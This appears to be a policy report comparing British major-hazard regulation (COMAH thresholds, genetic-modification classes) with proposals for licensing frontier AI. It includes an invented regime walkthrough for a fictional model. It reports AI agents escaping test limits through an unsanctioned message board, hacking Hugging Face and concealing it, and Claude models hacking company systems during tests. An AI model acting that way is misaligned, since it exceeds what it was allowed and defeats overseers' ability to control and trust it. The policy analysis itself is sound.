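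A site with 25 tonnes of hydrogen and 120 tonnes of LPG would be in the lower tier on either substance alone, because each quantity is above its lower threshold and well below its upper one. But as fractions of their upper thresholds, the quantities add up to 25/50 + 120/200 = 1.1, which puts the site in the upper tier. The operator could return it to the lower tier by cutting its LPG to 99 tonnes, which would bring the sum to 0.995.

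The operator works out separate sums for hazards to health, physical hazards such as fire and explosion, and hazards to the environment, and any one of them can decide the tier. Hydrogen and LPG both burn, so they go into the same sum. Suppose instead that the site holds 25 tonnes of hydrogen and half a tonne of phosgene, a poisonous gas that does not burn. The physical sum is 25/50, or 0.5, and the health sum is 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. Neither reaches 1, so the site stays in the lower tier, even though the two added together would exceed 1. A substance that is both toxic and flammable goes into both sums. The operator can ignore a substance if the site holds no more than 2 per cent of the relevant threshold and keeps it where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

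The rule is arithmetic, so a manager and an inspector with the same stock list should get the same answer. But the tier takes no account of how well the operator runs the site, so a careful company with 51 tonnes of hydrogen has heavier duties than a careless one with 49.

### What every site must do

Operators in both tiers must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to demonstrate to the authority that they have done so. This wording is stricter than that of the general duties, which require only what is reasonably practicable, but the practical difference is small. HSE's summary for operators, *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*, explains that requiring operators to limit the consequences of accidents implies that some risk will remain. The authority therefore interprets "all measures necessary" proportionately,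 and expects operators to reduce risks to people as low as reasonably practicable and to use the best available techniques to protect the environment.

The operator must also notify the authority within a reasonable time before it starts building, and again before it starts operating if anything has changed. The notification must identify the person in charge, the substances, their quantities and physical form, and what the site will do with them. It must also describe the surroundings, including neighbours that could cause an accident or make one worse. The operator must give advance notice of any significant change in the quantities or processes, and of permanent closure. These notifications give the authorities the information they lacked before Flixborough.

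Every operator must then write a major accident prevention policy, which sets out its aims, the responsibilities of its managers and their commitment to improving control of the hazards. HSE expects most of these policies to be short. The detail is in the safety management system, which puts the policy into practice and must cover training, identifying hazards, operating procedures, plant changes, emergencies and audit. A lower-tier operator keeps the policy on file and does not have to submit it for approval. It must review the policy at least every five years, and sooner if a change in its stocks or processes could significantly affect the risk.

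Inspection makes the regime more than paperwork at lower-tier sites. The authority must have an inspection programme for every establishment, and inspections must not depend on the operator having sent in a report. After each inspection, the authority has four months to tell the operator what to put right. If it finds an important breach, it must inspect again within six months. According to HSE's *Public information on establishments subject to COMAH 2015*, the authority decides each year which sites to inspect based on the substances, the activity and the people or habitats nearby. It also publishes its inspectors' guides to particular topics, so operators can check themselves against them even if no inspector comes (Environment Agency, 2025).

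### What the upper tier adds

An upper-tier operator must do all of this and also write a safety report. The report must show that the operator has identified the possible major accidents, taken the necessary measures to prevent them and limit the damage, and built enough safety and reliability into the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the plant. It must describe the possible accidents in detail, with either their probability or the conditions in which they might occur, and name the organisations that helped to write it. The authority also uses the report to advise on what others may build nearby.

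The operator must review the report at least every five years, after a major accident, when new knowledge about the hazards justifies it, and before any modification that could significantly affect them. If the review leads to no changes, the operator must tell the authority that too.

Upper-tier sites need two emergency plans. The operator writes the internal plan for the site, after consulting its workers, the emergency services, the local authority and health bodies. HSE expects it to cover unlikely but very serious events, such as the catastrophic failure of a storage vessel. The local authority writes the external plan for the surrounding area, normally within six months of getting the necessary information from the operator. Both plans must be tested at least every three years. The competent authority can exempt the local authority from writing an external plan if it concludes from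 the safety report that no accident on the site could create a major hazard outside.

For every site, the authority publishes the operator's name, a plain explanation of what it does, the main dangers of its substances, how people would be warned of an accident and when an inspector last made a routine visit. Oil and Gas UK's *COMAH and Hazardous Substances Legislation* notes that lower-tier operators had to provide public information for the first time in 2015. For upper-tier sites, the authority also publishes the main accident scenarios and the measures that control them. Upper-tier operators must send safety instructions, without being asked, to every home, school and hospital in the area that an accident could affect, and must send them again at least every five years.

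HSE's *Detailed analysis of response to CD 266*, which covers the consultation on the draft regulations, records that 75 of the 104 people and organisations who answered the question expected problems with releasing safety reports on request. They worried that terrorists could use the reports to choose targets and that competitors could learn commercial secrets. HSE pointed out that the public could already ask for the reports under the law on environmental information. The regulations let an operator explain why particular information should stay private, and the authority must consider that explanation when someone asks for the information. An AI developer would have a similar complaint if its safety case described how to misuse its model, and a stronger one if the description alone were enough to help an attacker.

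### The legal force of a safety report

COMAH is easy to mistake for a licensing system, and official and industry descriptions of it differ. HSE's *Permanent manuals* files its guidance on assessing COMAH safety reports under "permissioning", while Oil and Gas UK's *Control of Major Accidents*, a guide that mostly describes the 1999 rules, says "No consent is required". Both are partly right, because the rules differ for new and existing sites.

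A company that plans a new upper-tier site must send the authority a safety report before it builds and again before it operates. It may not start building or operating until it has received the authority's conclusions on the report. The same applies to an operator that wants to modify a site in a way that changes its stock of dangerous substances. The authority must respond within a reasonable time, but the regulations do not define that in days, so the authority can delay a project by not finishing its work.

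Once the operator receives the authority's conclusions on its safety report, it may go ahead unless the authority prohibits it. The regulations do not require the conclusions to be favourable and, unlike an offshore operator, the operator does not need the authority to formally accept the report. If the report leaves some questions open, the authority will therefore demand more work, but it will not necessarily stop the plant from opening. An existing site can keep running while the authority reads a revised report.

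The authority can enforce its assessment by prohibiting operation. It must stop all or part of a site from operating if the operator's measures to prevent or limit accidents are "seriously deficient". This duty is stronger than the ordinary power under section 22 of the 1974 Act, which lets inspectors choose whether to issue a prohibition notice. In judging the measures, the authority must consider any serious failure to do what inspectors asked for earlier. It may also stop a site whose operator has failed to send a required notification or report on time. Operators can appeal to an employment tribunal, as they can against an ordinary notice. Breaking the regulations is a crime with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, a fine or both. The authority commits no offence if it fails to carry out its duties.

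The duty to prohibit has a high threshold, and much poor practice could fall short of "seriously deficient". The authority can use improvement notices in those cases. But the burden of acting is on the regulator, so if inspectors are short of time or unsure, a COMAH site keeps operating, whereas an offshore installation would have to wait. This difference would matter for AI models, because a regulator might often be unsure about them.

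Under planning law, a company does need consent to keep more than set amounts of hazardous substances on a piece of land. This hazardous substances consent usually comes from the local planning authority, which consults HSE. The authority decides whether the site is suitable, given who lives and works nearby, but it doesn't license the company itself. COMAH covers how the operator then runs the site.

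The authority charges operators the full cost of the time its staff spend supervising each site, so upper-tier operators pay higher fees and have more paperwork.

Estimates of the number of COMAH sites vary. *Upper Tier vs Lower Tier COMAH Sites*, published by HSE Blog, a private website unconnected to the regulator, gives around 950 in Great Britain, including 680 in England. CATCH (2025), an industry training body, refers to more than 700 in the UK. Neither total separates the two tiers, but anyone can look up a site's tier on HSE's public register.

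### Moving across the line

When a company chooses to change tier, the regulations treat the change like a new site. A lower-tier operator that wants to add a tank and so pass the upper threshold must first send a safety report and wait for the authority's conclusions.

A site can also change tier when officials reclassify a substance, even if nothing on the site has changed. The operator then has one year to notify the authority and write its prevention policy, and two years to produce a safety report and an internal emergency plan. Since the end of 2020, Great Britain has kept its own list of mandatory classifications, so this can happen without any change in European law. These deadlines are reasonable for a plant that has been running safely for years, but they would be long for an AI model, since developers now often replace their best models within months.

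Of the 77 respondents who told HSE whether the 2015 switch to the new classification system would affect them, ten expected to change tier or to move in or out of COMAH. Many others were waiting for their suppliers to reclassify their products. Two firms told HSE they could come into scope at short notice because they stored goods from several suppliers who classified them differently. Another operator said it might manage its stock to stay in the lower tier.

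Keeping stock below a threshold is legal, and the law should sometimes encourage it, since a site with less chlorine can do less harm. It is less welcome if the company splits the same material between two places or takes more frequent deliveries, because moving dangerous goods has its own risks. The thresholds apply to each establishment, meaning the whole location under one operator's control, so two neighbouring companies can each stay below a threshold that they would exceed as a single company.

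COMAH deals with risks between neighbouring sites partly through "domino groups". The authority must identify establishments where a major accident at one could make an accident at another more likely or more serious. It tells each operator who the others are, and they must exchange information and take each other's hazards into account in their policies, safety reports and emergency plans. They must also tell nearby sites outside COMAH that they are close to such a group. Being in a domino group does not move an establishment into a higher tier.

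HSE also asked respondents whether upper-tier operators should write safety reports both before construction and before operation. Of 112 who answered, 66 agreed, 19 disagreed and 27 said that the question did not apply to them. Most saw the value of both reports, but several worried about delays while they waited for the authority and about paying for two assessments. Some suggested meetings with the authority in place of the first report. The government kept both stages.

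### Genetic modification: grading by assessed danger

Weight does not help in deciding how to regulate a laboratory, because a few drops of a modified virus can be more dangerous than a tank of modified yeast, and living things can multiply after they escape. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014, which apply in Great Britain, therefore require the person responsible for the work to assess its risk before starting, and the result determines how much permission is needed.

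Britain first required laboratories to notify genetic modification work in 1978. The government was responding to scientists' warnings in the mid-1970s about what might happen if bacteria with new genes escaped, not to a disaster. British safety laws have usually followed an accident and an inquiry, so this exception is useful to anyone who thinks AI regulation should not wait for a disaster like Piper Alpha.

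"Contained use" means work in which barriers limit the organisms' contact with people and the environment. The barriers can be physical, such as a sealed cabinet, chemical, such as disinfectant, or biological, such as a mutation that stops a bacterium from surviving outside the laboratory. Separate laws cover the deliberate release of a modified organism, such as planting a crop in a field. The regulations have four classes for micro-organisms.

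| Class | Assessed risk | What has to happen before work starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | HSE acknowledges a notification of the premises; later class 1 projects there need no notification |
| 2 | Low | The laboratory notifies HSE of the project and, if the premises are new to this class of work, normally waits 45 days |
| 3 | Moderate | HSE and ministers, acting jointly, give written consent |
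| 4 | High | HSE and ministers, acting jointly, give written consent |

The assessment begins with the organism the scientists want to modify, the genetic material they will insert, and the vector, which is the piece of DNA or virus that carries the material in. The scientists assign a provisional class based on how the modified organism could harm people or the environment, and how severe and likely that harm is. They then work out which containment measures the project needs, from basic good laboratory practice at level 1 to sealed, highly specialised laboratories at level 4, and use these to decide the final class.

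Suppose a team wants to put a gene for a harmless human protein into a weakened strain of *E. coli* long used in laboratories. The project would normally be class 1. Putting the same gene into a strain that causes food poisoning would normally make it class 2, because that strain is already dangerous. If the team instead gave the weakened strain a gene for a powerful toxin, the class could rise even though the host was harmless. The assessment can also lower the class. A virus stripped of the genes it needs to reproduce may need less containment than the original.

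The scientists must get advice on the assessment from a genetic modification safety committee, which their own institution sets up. If they are in doubt between two classes, they must use the stricter containment unless they have enough evidence to persuade the authority that less will do. For classes 3 and 4, the authority normally decides within 90 days for the first such project at the premises and within 45 days for later ones, not counting time spent waiting for further information. The authority can attach conditions to a consent and can later change or withdraw the consent.

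Animals and plants do not fit the four classes. A laboratory has to notify HSE of work on them if the modified organism is more dangerous to people than its unmodified parent. This test is cruder, but it has a clear baseline. Scientists know a good deal about ordinary mice, for example, so they can assess how much danger a modification adds.

The system puts most of HSE's effort where the danger seems greatest and lets routine research go ahead with little delay. It depends heavily on the people doing the work grading it honestly and competently. If a laboratory wrongly puts a project in class 1 at premises it has already notified, HSE may learn nothing about the project until an inspector visits. An operator under COMAH can also hide its stock, but it doesn't need to exercise judgement to establish whether it has 60 tonnes of hydrogen.

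Scientists have good reason to judge an organism's hazard carefully, since they would be the first to catch anything that escaped. They also have decades of experience with many of the organisms and can consult published lists that rank natural pathogens by hazard. Classification is harder when an experiment gives an organism an ability that its parent lacked, because nobody can be sure how strong the ability will be until the experiment is done. For AI, a threshold based on the computing power used in training would work like COMAH's tonnage thresholds, since a developer can calculate the amount in advance. A threshold based on what a model can do would require the kind of judgement that a laboratory makes, often about abilities that the developer discovers only after training.

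## The case for a permission tier above general duties for AI

Supporters of a permission regime for frontier AI argue that the technology now meets the conditions that led Parliament to add a second layer of regulation for offshore platforms, chemical works and nuclear reactors. They say an accident could hurt a very large number of people, developers understand their systems far better than any official does, the technology changes too fast for detailed rules, and only a few companies build the most capable models. Some supporters would license training itself, some would control only release, and others would let a developer go ahead unless the regulator objected.

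### Conditions that AI shares with older hazards

HSE associates permission regimes with activities that could kill many people in one event. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives larger examples of catastrophic harm, including tens of thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. By comparison, Piper Alpha killed 167 people. Buhl, Sett and colleagues thought future systems might help people make biological weapons, or might act so independently that nobody could control them.

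Supporters can now cite incidents as well as forecasts. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, described the incident in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter asking the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Offshore law counts a large gas leak as a major accident even if it never ignites. By the same reasoning, an escape from a test would be a serious event, even though the hack was nothing like an offshore platform fire.

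AISI wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, on 29 November 2026 to warn, with high uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, in a session transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The warning is still a forecast, but it counts for more than a campaigner's because AISI has unusually good access to the models. Britain has also regulated on the strength of scientists' warnings alone before, in the case of genetic modification.

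The argument from knowledge carries over most directly from industry. Operators write safety cases because they know their plant best, and Buhl and colleagues expect the same arrangement to make use of developers' expertise and money. Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that only developers can deal with some of the risks. If a model can help someone to hack a bank, the firms that build products on it have neither the expertise nor the means to change that. The government can therefore either ask a few developers once to make their models resist misuse or ask thousands of intermediaries who cannot do it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights makes a similar complaint from a different starting point in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), saying that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

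Regulators have less public knowledge to draw on for AI than they had for nuclear power. A peer observed in a Lords debate reported by Parallel Parliament (2026) that early nuclear technology came out of government laboratories, while private companies are developing AI. Officials therefore depend on what the companies choose to show them. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, complained to Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Under the safety case approach proposed by Buhl and colleagues, the reviewer would assume that a system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument that it is not. Section 40 of the 1974 Act puts a similar burden on employers, but only after a prosecution has begun.

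Robens's objection to detailed rules applies more strongly to AI than it did to factories, because AI changes much faster. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly program, and that they now do most of the programming at the big AI developers. A rule about particular tests or safeguards could be obsolete before it came into force, but a duty to justify each new model would still make sense. Buhl and colleagues call safety cases "future-proof" for this reason. That is a little optimistic, since they also concede that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and a flexible format does not solve that problem.

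The small number of companies matters because close supervision is expensive. ONR can supervise reactors so closely only because there are so few. When the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry into AI in October 2026, it could question OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on a single panel. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models. But most of those companies are American or Chinese, so it is unclear whether a British rule could bind them.

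### Why a general duty might not be enough

A general duty depends on inspectors who find out about a danger and then act on it. AISI learns about models only when developers let it, and it can only advise on what it finds. Ritchie compares it to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers or fire exits. The voluntary arrangement could also weaken as it becomes more important. Companies now get a useful free service from AISI, but a company that AISI tells about a serious new risk may face negligence claims because it knew. Ritchie expects companies to become less willing to share their models as the models get more dangerous.

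The cost test is another weakness of the general duty, because its result depends on the estimated chance of an accident. Suppose a model has a chance of one in 100,000 a year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, the same as for a chemical plant that could kill ten people once in 1,000 years. A safeguard that halved the risk would avert 0.005 deaths a year. At HSE's old figure of £1 million for each death, multiplied by ten for a risk close to intolerable, the developer would have to pay for the safeguard if it cost up to £50,000 a year, which is very little for a company that trains frontier models. If the true chance were one in 100, the limit would be £50 million a year. No accident record exists to show which estimate is nearer, so a developer and an inspector could disagree in good faith by a factor of a thousand. A permission regime makes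 the developer defend its estimate before anyone is exposed to the risk, though it does not remove the disagreement.

Ministers have preferred to regulate AI where people use it. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, gave that answer in April 2026 when asked about requiring independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive abilities (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Supporters of a permission tier mostly accept this approach for ordinary AI. Ritchie, for instance, wants rules on models as well as on use, just as the law covers both how people drive and whether cars have seatbelts.

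### What the proposals would require

Buhl and colleagues propose the least compulsory approach. They ask governments to encourage companies to write and share safety cases, and to consider using those cases to check compliance with any future regulation. A developer would write the case before a major decision, an independent reviewer would examine it, and then the company's board or a regulator would decide. Buhl and colleagues distinguish safety cases from the safety frameworks that several developers already publish. A framework is a company-wide policy that typically lists dangerous abilities and the extra precautions each would trigger. A safety case covers one system and must also explain why staying within the framework makes that system safe enough.

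The most important British proposal is the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The committee has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats. It found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

- The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
- It has no statutory power to get access to models.
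- Nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims.
- Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are insufficient.
- Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
- They do not have to report incidents.
- The government has no power to restrict or halt deployment.
- Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse are too weak.
- Victims lack adequate means of redress.
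- Whistleblowers lack adequate protection.

The committee made recommendations on each gap and listed five approaches that it thought might all be necessary: a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, targeted legislation, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm resembles the general duties in Britain's 1974 safety law, while the evidence before release, the independent checks and the power to halt deployment belong to a permission regime. The committee also wants the government, accountable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, whereas the numerical limits offshore come from HSE's guidance.

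The committee argues that regulation would help the economy, contrary to the usual argument about red tape. It cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to output, but expects people and businesses to hold back from using the technology if they do not trust it. It also thinks Britain could export its skill in testing AI, which is more plausible if British law creates demand for testing.

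ControlAI, a campaign group, would go much further. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into an independent regulator with three kinds of licence:

- A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. It would have to show how it planned to reduce the risks and shut the system down.
- A data centre or cloud provider would need a compute licence if its machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. It would have to track its hardware and know its customers.
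- A company building on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically if the changes did not significantly increase the model's capabilities.

A data centre exactly at the second threshold would need 10⁸ seconds, or about three years, to train a model at the first. ControlAI's second threshold is therefore low enough to cover facilities that could do a large training run only slowly or by pooling their machines.

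ControlAI also wants outright bans, even below the thresholds, on building systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and on using AI to improve other AI systems. According to AISI's letter, companies are already using AI to build their next models, so the second ban would stop existing work. British major-hazard law seldom bans an activity outright. Operators usually have to explain how they will control the danger, and the regulator refuses permission if the explanation is poor.

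Ritchie's proposal is milder than ControlAI's, and they differ on AISI's role. Ritchie would make developers' voluntary commitments on testing enforceable through a new regulator, and keep that regulator separate from AISI, with strict limits on what the two could share. Otherwise developers might tell AISI less, for fear that the regulator would use the information against them. But combining the two would put the government's best technical staff in the body that makes the decisions, and a regulator without AISI's knowledge could do little more than read what developers sent it.

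Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes American legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan comes from a company that would have to obey it, but Anthropic's record on the subject is mixed. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the main bill then before Congress and might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was.

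*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three American proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing regime, in which a developer could not release an advanced model without approval. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

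Approving differs from blocking in the same way that offshore law differs from COMAH. Under MONITOR, a developer would have to wait if the regulator were unsure, as an offshore operator does. Under a power to block, the developer could release the model unless officials had finished their work and were confident enough to intervene. Groups outside government have asked for more than a power to block. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and others in calling for standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent audits, and more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

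### One invented model under a complete regime

None of these proposals sets out a full regime like Britain's. The table gives an example of one, based on British provisions and, where they exist, proposals for AI. The last column shows what the example adds to these sources.

| Step | British provision | Proposed for AI by | Added for the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | 1974 Act, sections 2, 3 and 40 | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (duty to prevent harm) | The cost test and the developer's burden of proof |
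| Notification of a training run | COMAH notification; offshore design notification | ControlAI (as a licence); Amodei (power to block) | Comments from the regulator in place of a licence |
| Safety case | Offshore regulations of 2015 | Buhl and colleagues; ControlAI | Formal acceptance; evidence about management |
| Hold point: internal deployment | Nuclear hold points | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (controls); ARI (examination); Amodei (a wait) | The regulator's consent |
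| Hold point: limited release | Nuclear hold points | Ritchie (public control of early access) | A separate stage with its own consent |
| Hold point: general release | Nuclear hold points; offshore acceptance | MONITOR Act | Evidence from the limited release |
| Hold point: release of weights | Nuclear hold points | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (stronger safeguards) | A case that assumes users will remove the safeguards |
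| Verification | Offshore verification scheme | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee; ARI; Burnham | Reports that go straight to the regulator |
| Material change | Offshore regulations of 2015 | Buhl and colleagues; ControlAI | Adding up successive rounds of training |
| Power to prohibit | 1974 Act, section 22; COMAH; offshore suspension | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee; ControlAI; the three US proposals | A duty to act, covering part of a service if that is enough |

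Marram, an invented company in Leeds, already sells a small model that drafts appointment letters for dentists. That product needs no approval, but Marram must keep its risks as low as reasonably practicable, and an inspector who learned of a serious danger could stop the product. If Marram were prosecuted, it would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. Most AI companies would never deal with any other part of the regime.

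Marram then plans a much larger model, Marram 5, which will take 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, well above any threshold Parliament is likely to choose and 30 times ControlAI's. The company notifies the regulator of the computing power and data it will use, the abilities it expects, how it will protect the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy) and what its own staff will do with the model. As with an oil platform's design, the regulator has three months to comment but does not approve anything. It points out that the training data includes detailed papers on making viruses spread more easily. Marram can remove the papers now with almost no effort, but making a finished model forget them would be much harder.

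Timing would be tighter than offshore. A platform takes years to build, so a slow regulator can still catch up. With machines that perform 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, training takes 6 million seconds, or about ten weeks, which is less than the time allowed for comments. Marram must therefore notify the regulator while it is still planning, and ControlAI would say the company should not start at all until it had a licence.

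Before anyone at Marram uses the finished model for real work, the company submits a safety case. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. In their example sketch, the objective is that the model should have less than a one in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. That is 10,000 times lower than HSE's limit for the loss of a platform's refuge, partly because the event would be so much worse. It is doubtful whether any evidence could support such a figure.

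The sketch relies on an inability argument, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Marram's tests support that claim for biological weapons but not for hacking, because Marram 5 breaks into several simulated company networks. For hacking, Marram has to argue instead that its safeguards will stop people from misusing the model and that the model will not hack of its own accord. Marram must also describe how it manages safety, including who can halt the model at night and how one shift tells the next about an unresolved alert. The sketch concentrates on the model, but Piper Alpha was lost partly because a permit was badly filed, and an AI company could misplace a warning in a similar way.

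Marram then reaches the first hold point, where it wants to use Marram 5 internally to write code for the model's successor. Under rules that covered only release, the regulator would have no say in this, even though the July incident happened during a test. The regulator consents on condition that the model works on an isolated network, that Marram records everything the model does, and that a named employee reviews its code before anyone uses it. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would apply here too. A company might object that rivals abroad would use the time to get ahead, and this objection would be stronger if only Britain had the rule.

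Next, Marram plans to give the model to 40 banks, hospitals and utilities so they can find weaknesses in their own systems before criminals do. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 with its Mythos model, whose hacking abilities it thought too dangerous for general release. Ritchie objects that American executives chose who got early access, and that the British government had no formal influence. In the example, Marram still proposes the list, but the regulator can ask why a water company is missing from it. The regulator also checks how the 40 organisations will keep the model from leaking.

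After three months, Marram applies for general release through its own servers, the stage that the MONITOR Act would control. Its safety case now includes evidence from real use, such as how often the safeguards failed and how quickly staff noticed. The regulator accepts the revised case, but Marram remains responsible if it turns out to be wrong.

Marram also wants to publish the model's weights. Users could then run the model on their own machines, strip out its refusals and copy it freely. The safeguards in the accepted case all run on Marram's servers, so they would not cover these copies. Marram could only argue that the model is unable to do serious harm without safeguards, and the hacking tests have already shown that it could. The regulator refuses consent, and the refusal stands during any appeal. A smaller model with no dangerous abilities would easily pass this hold point, so the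 rule does not ban open weights.

An independent verifier has been working since before training began. It checks the safety-critical elements, which for Marram 5 are the filter that blocks requests for help with hacking, the system that monitors the model's behaviour, the locks on the weights and the means of shutting the model down. It may not check anything it helped to build. Burnham told MPs that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing their risks, and that these experts might work inside the laboratories. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Unlike an offshore verifier, Marram's verifier sends every report to the regulator and the company at the same time, so the company cannot redact it first.

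Developers keep training their models after release, so the regime needs a test for when a change is material. Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a year of improvements in the way people use the model and for additional training of up to about 10 per cent of the original computing power. A new safety case is due once either allowance runs out. For Marram 5, 10 per cent is 3 × 10²⁵ operations, three times ControlAI's threshold for a training licence. Suppose Marram carries out three rounds of extra training, each of 1.2 × 10²⁵. None is material alone, but together they come to 3.6 × 10²⁵, so Marram needs a new case before it can put the third round into service. Counting the rounds together stops small changes from building up without review, a problem that offshore law leaves largely to its five-yearly review.

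Five months after general release, a researcher finds a wording that gets requests past the hacking filter. Marram restricts some accounts and reports the problem to the regulator within 24 hours, as an offshore operator would have to. The regulator finds the safeguards seriously deficient, so the COMAH rule requires it to prohibit the operation or part of it. It orders Marram to stop the model running code for the public until the filter works, but lets hospitals and banks continue under supervision because some of them now rely on the model to defend their systems. Marram complies the same afternoon. It can do so only because every copy of the model is still on its own machines or with 40 organisations that it can name.

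## The views against a statutory permission tier

Critics oppose a permission tier for different reasons. Some think existing law already covers the uses of AI that matter. Others think AISI's voluntary testing works and that a regulator would spoil it. A few researchers would rather regulate companies, or strengthen society's defences, than license individual models. Campaigners for a pause or a cap on AI think approving models one at a time would be too weak.

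### Existing law on the use of AI

The government's policy is to regulate AI "at the point of use", meaning that whoever regulates an activity also regulates the AI in it. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a technology minister, replied that expert regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Britain has no dedicated AI regulator and relies on the existing authorities for competition, human rights, health and safety and other fields, Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026.

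HSE's published approach to AI rests on the 1974 Act. HSE considers that the Act applies whatever the technology, because it sets goals without prescribing how to reach them. An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risks, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE also regulates AI in the design, manufacture and supply of machinery and other products for use at work. It wants AI to stop being a novel risk, so that employers manage it like any other.

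Suppose a warehouse company lets an AI system direct its forklift trucks. The company knows where people walk and how fast the trucks go, and it can fence off aisles, cap speeds or keep a supervisor on the floor. An inspector can judge those precautions without knowing how anyone trained the model. A solicitor's office using the same model to summarise letters needs none of those precautions. The best argument for regulating use is that the danger often depends on the setting, which an official licensing the model would not know.

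HSE's central principle, that whoever creates a risk is best placed to control it, also supports the reply. A warehouse that uses a model can keep trucks away from people, but it cannot stop the model from helping a stranger make a weapon. Ritchie made this point about bank hacking and extends it to models that start sexual conversations with children and models that escape human control. Only the developer can fix these problems, by improving the safeguards, limiting access or not building the model.

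The incidents of summer 2026 support Ritchie. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July during an internal evaluation and took steps to conceal what they had done, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026). Days after OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cyber security tests. In both cases the harm came from the developer's own testing. No customer was using the model, so a regulator at the point of use would have had nobody to inspect. HSE would probably have had no role either, since nobody's physical safety was at stake.

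Even some opponents of a central regulator accept this reply. Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, proposes private oversight in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues there that rules on use can easily become onerous, and that even well-designed ones would not be enough.

Kanishka Narayan, who is now the AI minister and sits in the cabinet, made a bolder claim at the Labour conference in autumn 2026. He said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model here. He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that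 trains on unlicensed material may infringe copyright, but it is unlikely to commit a crime, and the usual consequence is a lawsuit from the copyright owners. A ban on training in Britain would also do little about models that companies train in California and sell here.

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gives ministers a new power to make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used it by mid-October, according to Rough.

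### Voluntary testing and AISI's early access

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the voluntary system on 8 July 2026, to the Commons committee that later called for legislation. The transcript is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no authority to make companies hand over their models before release. Narayan replied that, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had access to models before deployment because of a statute. He said Britain was the only country outside the United States that could test the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before deployment. He said it had achieved this through the skill of its officials, not through regulation, so anyone who wanted to change the method had to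 show that the new one would do better. He did not rule out legislation.

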